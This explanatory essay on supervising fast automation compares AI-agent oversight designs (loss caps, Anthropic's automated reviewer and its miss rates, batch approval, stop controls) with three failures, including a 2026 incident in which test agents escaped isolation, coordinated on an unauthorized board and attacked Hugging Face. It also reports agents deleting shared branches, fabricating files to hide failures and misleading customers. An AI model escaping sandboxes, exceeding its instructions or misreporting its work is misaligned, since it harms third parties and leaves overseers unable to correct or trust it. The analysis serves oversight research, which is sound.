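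A sensible plan can still permit too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An agent can also depart from its plan, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

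Checkpoints limit how far a mistake can spread. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of being a mistake that the agent doesn't correct. With a checkpoint every 60 actions, 45% of the stretches between checkpoints contain a mistake. With one every 10 actions, about 10% do, but the reviewer then has 72 checkpoints an hour instead of 12. At 2 minutes each, reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take 144 minutes instead of 24.

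The agent can also pause to ask questions, as in event-triggered control. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only if the agent can tell when it is unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

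### Limits on what the agent can do

An operating envelope for an AI agent may include permissions (which files it can change), budgets (how much it can spend) and isolation (which networks it can reach). *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the envelope in a specification before the agents start. Software outside the agents then checks their interactions against the specification, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agents' self-restraint. The software also pauses at set points for human permission.

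People still have to set and maintain the limits. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be configured and any task that needs the network weakens it. A broad permission can also make the other limits useless. For example, an agent that may run any Python program without asking can do almost anything by writing a program for it. Isolation can also fail, as it did before the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

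### A cap on losses between reviews

People can set a budget that limits an agent's total loss between reviews, instead of reviewing each action. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to $50, and a person checks its work once an hour. At one refund every 5 seconds, it could pay out $36,000 by mistake before the next check. If the payment system stops all refunds once they total $1,000, until a person has reviewed them, the agent could still lose $1,000 in 100 seconds. A faster agent could lose that amount sooner, but it couldn't lose more before the review.

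The shop chooses how much it can afford to lose, and the payment system enforces that cap however long the check takes, whereas the tank operator had to take the fastest drift as given and calculate how often to check. The cap must reset only when the person has finished the review. If it reset automatically every hour, the agent could lose $1,000 just before the hour and another $1,000 just after.

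The cap has to count all refunds because the payment system has no way to separate mistaken ones from deserved ones. If customers are normally due $600 an hour in refunds, the cap rarely interrupts the agent between hourly checks. At $3,000 an hour, the agent stops every 20 minutes, and the shop has to either accept the extra interruptions or raise the cap and risk a larger loss.

A cap doesn't help with an action that can do unacceptable harm by itself, such as publishing customers' medical records. Such actions still need individual approval, which may be feasible if they are rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. For an agent that acts 720 times an hour, that would mean about six actions to review each hour, taking 3 minutes in total. But the estimate is an average over many kinds of agent, and Claude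 itself classified the actions. A particular agent may take far more irreversible actions, and the software has to recognize them in advance.

Small losses can also add up across agents. If a company runs 200 agents with a cap of $1,000 each, one shared mistake can cost $200,000. A single cap shared by all the agents solves this within the company, but not when they deal with other firms' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

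The cap must also measure the right quantity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A cap on purchases would not have limited the discounts, but a cap on the difference between cost and price would have. Neither cap would have detected that the agent also misled people in the first trial.

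### A second model as reviewer

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have defaulted to what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which an automated reviewer approves or blocks actions. In the design Anthropic's engineers described, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second AI model. This model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning.

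The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. If all 720 of an agent's hourly actions went to the reviewer, the second step would cut false alarms from 61 an hour to 3. But the second step also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

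The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

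When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user is never told when the reviewer allows a dangerous action.

The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) in the test with paid testers. The testers had approved 800 of those and stopped only 6 that the reviewer allowed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

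The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test repeated 72 scenarios ten times, using attacks tuned against an older Claude model, so an attacker who targeted the current models might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

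### Approving finished work in batches

Programmers submit their work as pull requests, sets of proposed changes that a colleague checks and approves before they become part of the product. Agents can do the same. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning.

Reviewing an hour's 720 actions one at a time would take six hours. If those actions produce four pull requests that each take 10 minutes to check, reviewing the pull requests instead takes 40 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing actions in batches, partly because the reviewer can judge related actions together. They also cite evidence that developers assume code is correct once it passes its tests, though tests are a poor safeguard if the agent wrote them. Review time may also grow, since Anthropic reports that business customers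 who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. That increase would raise the review time in this example from 40 minutes to 50.

Batch approval works only for actions that can wait. An agent can leave its emails as drafts and make its database changes in a copy of the database, but it can't hold a trade for approval when the price will be gone in a minute.

When a reviewer questions one action, the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose an agent that maintains a shop's website wants to change how the site stores prices, and the reviewer needs 5 minutes to decide. In that time the agent could take 60 more actions, of which 12 use the new price format and 48 correct spelling mistakes. If the system holds only the 12, the agent can keep correcting spelling, and if the reviewer rejects the change, no later actions have to be undone.

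To decide which actions to hold, the system has to know which actions depend on which. A cautious rule is to hold anything that reads data written by the disputed action, but this misses actions that share a mistaken assumption with it. If the agent wanted to change the prices because it misunderstood the request, it may be correcting the wrong pages too.

### Stopping and later audit

Experienced users rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

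Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users also interrupt for reasons other than safety. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

A person can only interrupt an agent after it has done some of the damage. If the agent acts every 5 seconds, a person who is already watching and takes 20 seconds to react lets four more actions through, and one who returns after 5 minutes lets through 60. The stop control also has to be somewhere the agent can't access, or the agent could disable it.

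An audit comes later still, but the auditor can take more time. Suppose an auditor checks a random 120 of an hour's 720 actions and recognizes every bad one. The auditor has a one-in-six chance of finding a single bad action, but an 84% chance of finding at least one of ten. Random audits are therefore better at finding repeated faults than at finding a single disaster, which also requires an automatic search of the logs.

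### Fewer prompts or better reviewers

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this position, since agents are more useful when they stop less often, but its figures on approval fatigue support its objection to requiring approval for every action.

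Mitchell and colleagues agree that people can't pay attention to an endless series of prompts. They worry that people will lose awareness and skill, as they did with earlier automation, and become worse at judging the few decisions that remain. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward plans that are easy to skim.

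They propose measures that make reviewers think, such as having them record their own view before they see the agent's. They also propose that employers provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have them practise the work without AI. These measures take time, and people may dislike them. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. They answer the objection that better-aligned systems won't need oversight by noting that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. Much of their evidence comes from older forms of automation or from early studies, and they haven't tested their proposals together on AI agents.

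The main disagreement is whether fewer prompts strengthen oversight by freeing people to focus on plans and unusual cases, or weaken it because people stop following the work. The approval and interruption rates don't settle this, because they don't measure how many serious errors people catch once the routine prompts have gone.

Researchers, companies and government institutes at an AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 took a position between these two. They accepted that people can't approve each action in a long chain, and recommended that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. An agent that proves reliable may need fewer approvals over time. They also wanted monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, and a stop mechanism that the agent can't tamper with.

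### Open agency

In most of these arrangements, one agent both plans the work and carries it out. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) separates planning from execution. Some AI models generate competing plans, and others criticize them to help people choose. The slow human layer therefore compares alternatives instead of approving or rejecting a single proposal. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan as limited tasks with budgets and schedules.

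David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) adds mathematical verification. With help from AI, people would build a formal model of the relevant part of the world and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. A plan could go ahead only if software had verified that, according to the model, the plan would keep the risk of those outcomes low enough. People's main job would be to approve the model and the specification, and they could take months to do so.

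Drexler's proposal depends on critics that make different mistakes from the planners. If copies of one model fill both roles, they may miss the same problem. Dalrymple's guarantee is only as reliable as its model of the world. Engineers can write equations for a storage tank, but nobody has an equally reliable model of an office, its customers and its computer network. Auto mode has a small part of this structure. A separate model judges each action without seeing the agent's arguments, but the same agent still plans and acts.

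### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and resist relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action.

Whether the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply to an agent depends on what the agent is used for. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that screens job applications counts as high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent is not listed as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

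A stop button would be weak protection against a recruitment agent that rejects an applicant every 5 seconds. If somebody presses it after an hour, 720 people may already have received a rejection. If the agent instead saves its decisions as drafts for batch approval, a person can reverse them before they affect anyone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves room for such a design, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

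### Testing the analogy with control engineering

The tank operator can read the level, knows how fast it can drift, and has a gauge whose accuracy doesn't depend on the pump. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have none of these advantages.

A request such as "improve our website" has no setpoint, so the supervisor can't calculate an error. Reid and colleagues point out that long plans have no known right answer to compare with, and that early errors compound in every later step. Many tasks still have partial measurements, such as test results, spending or the number of changed files. Programming has more of these than most work, which is one reason agents do well at it. A supervisor can also set limits without a setpoint. For example, the payment system can enforce a $1,000 cap without any measure of good customer service.

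Calculating the drift bound requires knowing the fastest rate at which things can go wrong. An agent's behaviour can change with a new model, a new tool or a document it has just read, so past behaviour is a poor guide to the worst case. Even if nothing changed, evidence would accumulate slowly. After 10,000 actions without a serious error, which takes about 14 hours at one action every 5 seconds, the standard 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is still 0.03%. At that pace, a 0.03% rate would mean one serious error every 4.6 hours.

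Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements. But the supervisor arguably doesn't need to know the drift rate if something else limits it, as the refund cap does. Such limits work for money, data volumes and numbers of messages, but not for harms that nobody has thought to count.

The third difference, which is harder to deal with, is that an agent often writes the summary its supervisor reads, whereas a pump has no influence on the level gauge. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. A supervisor who relies on such reports may see no error when the error is large, and checking more often won't help if each check uses the same report.

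The remedy is to measure what the agent did independently of its own account. Auditors can compare the agent's summary with a raw log that the agent can't edit, and an automated reviewer can judge commands without seeing the agent's explanation. Both methods still depend on somebody recognizing a harmful action in the record.

The supervisor's performance also changes during the work, as the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers much as engineers check a gauge by applying a known level. The employer plants known errors in the agent's work and counts how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20 errors, the employer can arrange a break, bring in a second person or stop treating that reviewer's approvals as a safeguard.

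## Cases in which automation outran its supervisors

In three well-documented failures, an American broker's software traded shares by mistake for 45 minutes, the electricity grid of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and hundreds of AI agents attacked another company's computers over several days. The investigations give enough detail to compare how fast the automation acted, when people noticed and when they could still have stopped it.

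### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. A customer's order worked like a setpoint because the router had to stop once it had bought the requested number of shares.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Two years later, programmers moved the part that counted shares already traded and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's on/off flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. On that server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer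 detected when an order was complete.

On 1 August the faulty server processed 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded these orders as complete, but the router didn't receive that information, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

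The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen showed trades only after they happened, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the trades also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

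Knight's staff could have disconnected the router immediately, but the firm had no procedure for doing so. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point, the team removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had no automatic cap on its total exposure. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required automatic limits on firm-wide exposure. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

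In October 2013 the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the first enforcement action under that rule. Knight also agreed to have an independent consultant review its software installation, order routers, automatic capital limits and incident response. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC also criticized Knight's response to an error in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that system without checking whether other systems needed similar controls.

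### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

A power grid has layers of control too. Protection devices disconnect a plant or line, sometimes instantly, when the voltage leaves a set range. Controllers in power plants can correct the voltage within seconds. Operators in control rooms switch equipment over minutes, and market schedules determine how much each plant produces.

Power plants and operators control voltage mainly by adjusting reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment on the grid without delivering net energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and both power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can do this.

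Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts (MW), it absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, and the grid voltage rises. A plant that controlled the voltage would respond to the rise by absorbing more. Conventional plants had to follow a reactive-power target at least 75% of the time, and several large ones fell short. The rules set no penalty for missing the target and didn't specify how these plants should respond to sudden changes.

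Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* takes the timing from the final report of an expert panel that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up after the blackout. At 12:03 and again at 12:19, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, each time for a few minutes. Operators in Spain and France disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the swings. They damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage.

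At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise in many places. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW disconnected across several regions over the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and the last link failed three seconds later. More than 50 million people lost power, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours.

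The operators had already been working to stabilize the voltage. According to the slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest manually and ran out of time. An operator who recognized the problem within 20 seconds would have had 37 seconds left to switch reactors before the Granada disconnection.

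Spain's grid lacked enough fast automatic voltage control. It also had very little margin, because its 400 kV lines were allowed to reach 435 kV at times, while some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Other plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a reading of 435.4 kV for the first Badajoz disconnection, although the loss of generation may have affected that measurement. Emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but they were built mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and couldn't stop a cascade caused by rising voltage.

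The parties disagree about who should have supplied the missing voltage control. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argues that static devices such as reactors can't replace the dynamic control that certain plants must provide. Industry associations, in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), reply that the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control at the time. The panel assigned no liability. Its members included an expert from Red Eléctrica, but experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary led it.

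In March 2026 the panel recommended that renewable plants control voltage wherever possible and that shunt reactors switch automatically. It also wants Spain to keep its 400 kV grid at or below 420 kV, and grid operators to check the settings of protection devices. These recommendations are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether regulators and companies act on them.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

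OpenAI runs internal tests of how well its models can break into computer systems. During one test in July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from the internet and from each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack that began on 11 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about one every six seconds, day and night. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 73 eight-hour days to read them all.

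Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They also say their data missed a small part of the activity, so the counts are approximate.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how long the company took to recognize the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's observations were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after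 the attack began.

By then Hugging Face had already acted. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they no longer worked. The attack had also begun to wind down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. Agents remained active inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July, when staff began stopping the tests.

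OpenAI had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved the software.

The agents also had no good way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. The agents rarely gave up on such tasks, much as a controller winds up when it can't reach its setpoint. OpenAI now trains agents to report broken tasks or stop safely.

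The company also requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the activity can continue for up to half an hour before it is paused. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases.

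### Would faster people have helped?

The three supervisors had very different amounts of time.

| | Knight Capital | Iberian grid | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automation | About 1,500 trades a second | 2,010 MW disconnected in about 20 seconds | A message or file every 6 seconds |
| Early warning | 89 minutes before the market opened | 29 minutes before the final voltage rise | About six weeks before the attack |
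| Start of the harm | Around 9:30 a.m. | 12:32:57 p.m. | 11 July |
| When people noticed | At the market's opening | Operators were already managing the voltage | Alert after 8 days, link to Hugging Face after 9 |
| Time to intervene once the harm began | 45 minutes | Less than half a minute | About a day before many runs ended |
| How it ended | Staff stopped the orders | The grid collapsed | Many runs ended on 12 July, and staff began stopping the rest on 19 July |

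A faster human response would have helped most at Knight. If staff had disconnected the router after 5 minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million. They needed the authority to stop the router before they understood the fault, because their attempt to repair it made matters worse. On the Iberian grid, nobody could realistically have reacted fast enough once the voltage began its final rise. At OpenAI, a quicker response to the alert of 19 July would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have limited the activity inside OpenAI's own network.

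Automatic limits would also have had different effects in each case. A working position limit would probably have prevented nearly all of Knight's loss. In Spain, tighter disconnection limits on individual plants would have made the cascade worse, because each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others. The grid needed looser limits where the equipment could tolerate them, and automatic voltage control to keep the plants away from those limits. At OpenAI, an automatic pause could have prevented the attack if the monitor had flagged the early activity and been able to stop all the agents involved.

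In two of the cases, better reporting to supervisors offered the most time to act. Knight had an hour and a half to act on its e-mails, and OpenAI had about six weeks to act on what its team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the OpenAI case as a failure to act on several warnings. A report is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop the system. In Spain, clearer information about the remaining reactive power could have led operators to keep more in reserve that morning. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve could have prevented the cascade, but another message at 12:32 would not have helped.

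These cases can't show how often automation outruns its supervisors, because all three were chosen for having failed. Since the Purgatory entrapment, slip checks have stopped Mars rovers before they dug themselves in, but successful stops don't get long reports. Warnings also look clearer once investigators know what followed. The SEC doesn't say how many similar e-mails Knight's staff received on ordinary mornings. If they received a hundred every day, treating each as an emergency would have caused many needless shutdowns. To find out which warnings justify a stop, somebody would also have to count them on days when nothing went wrong.
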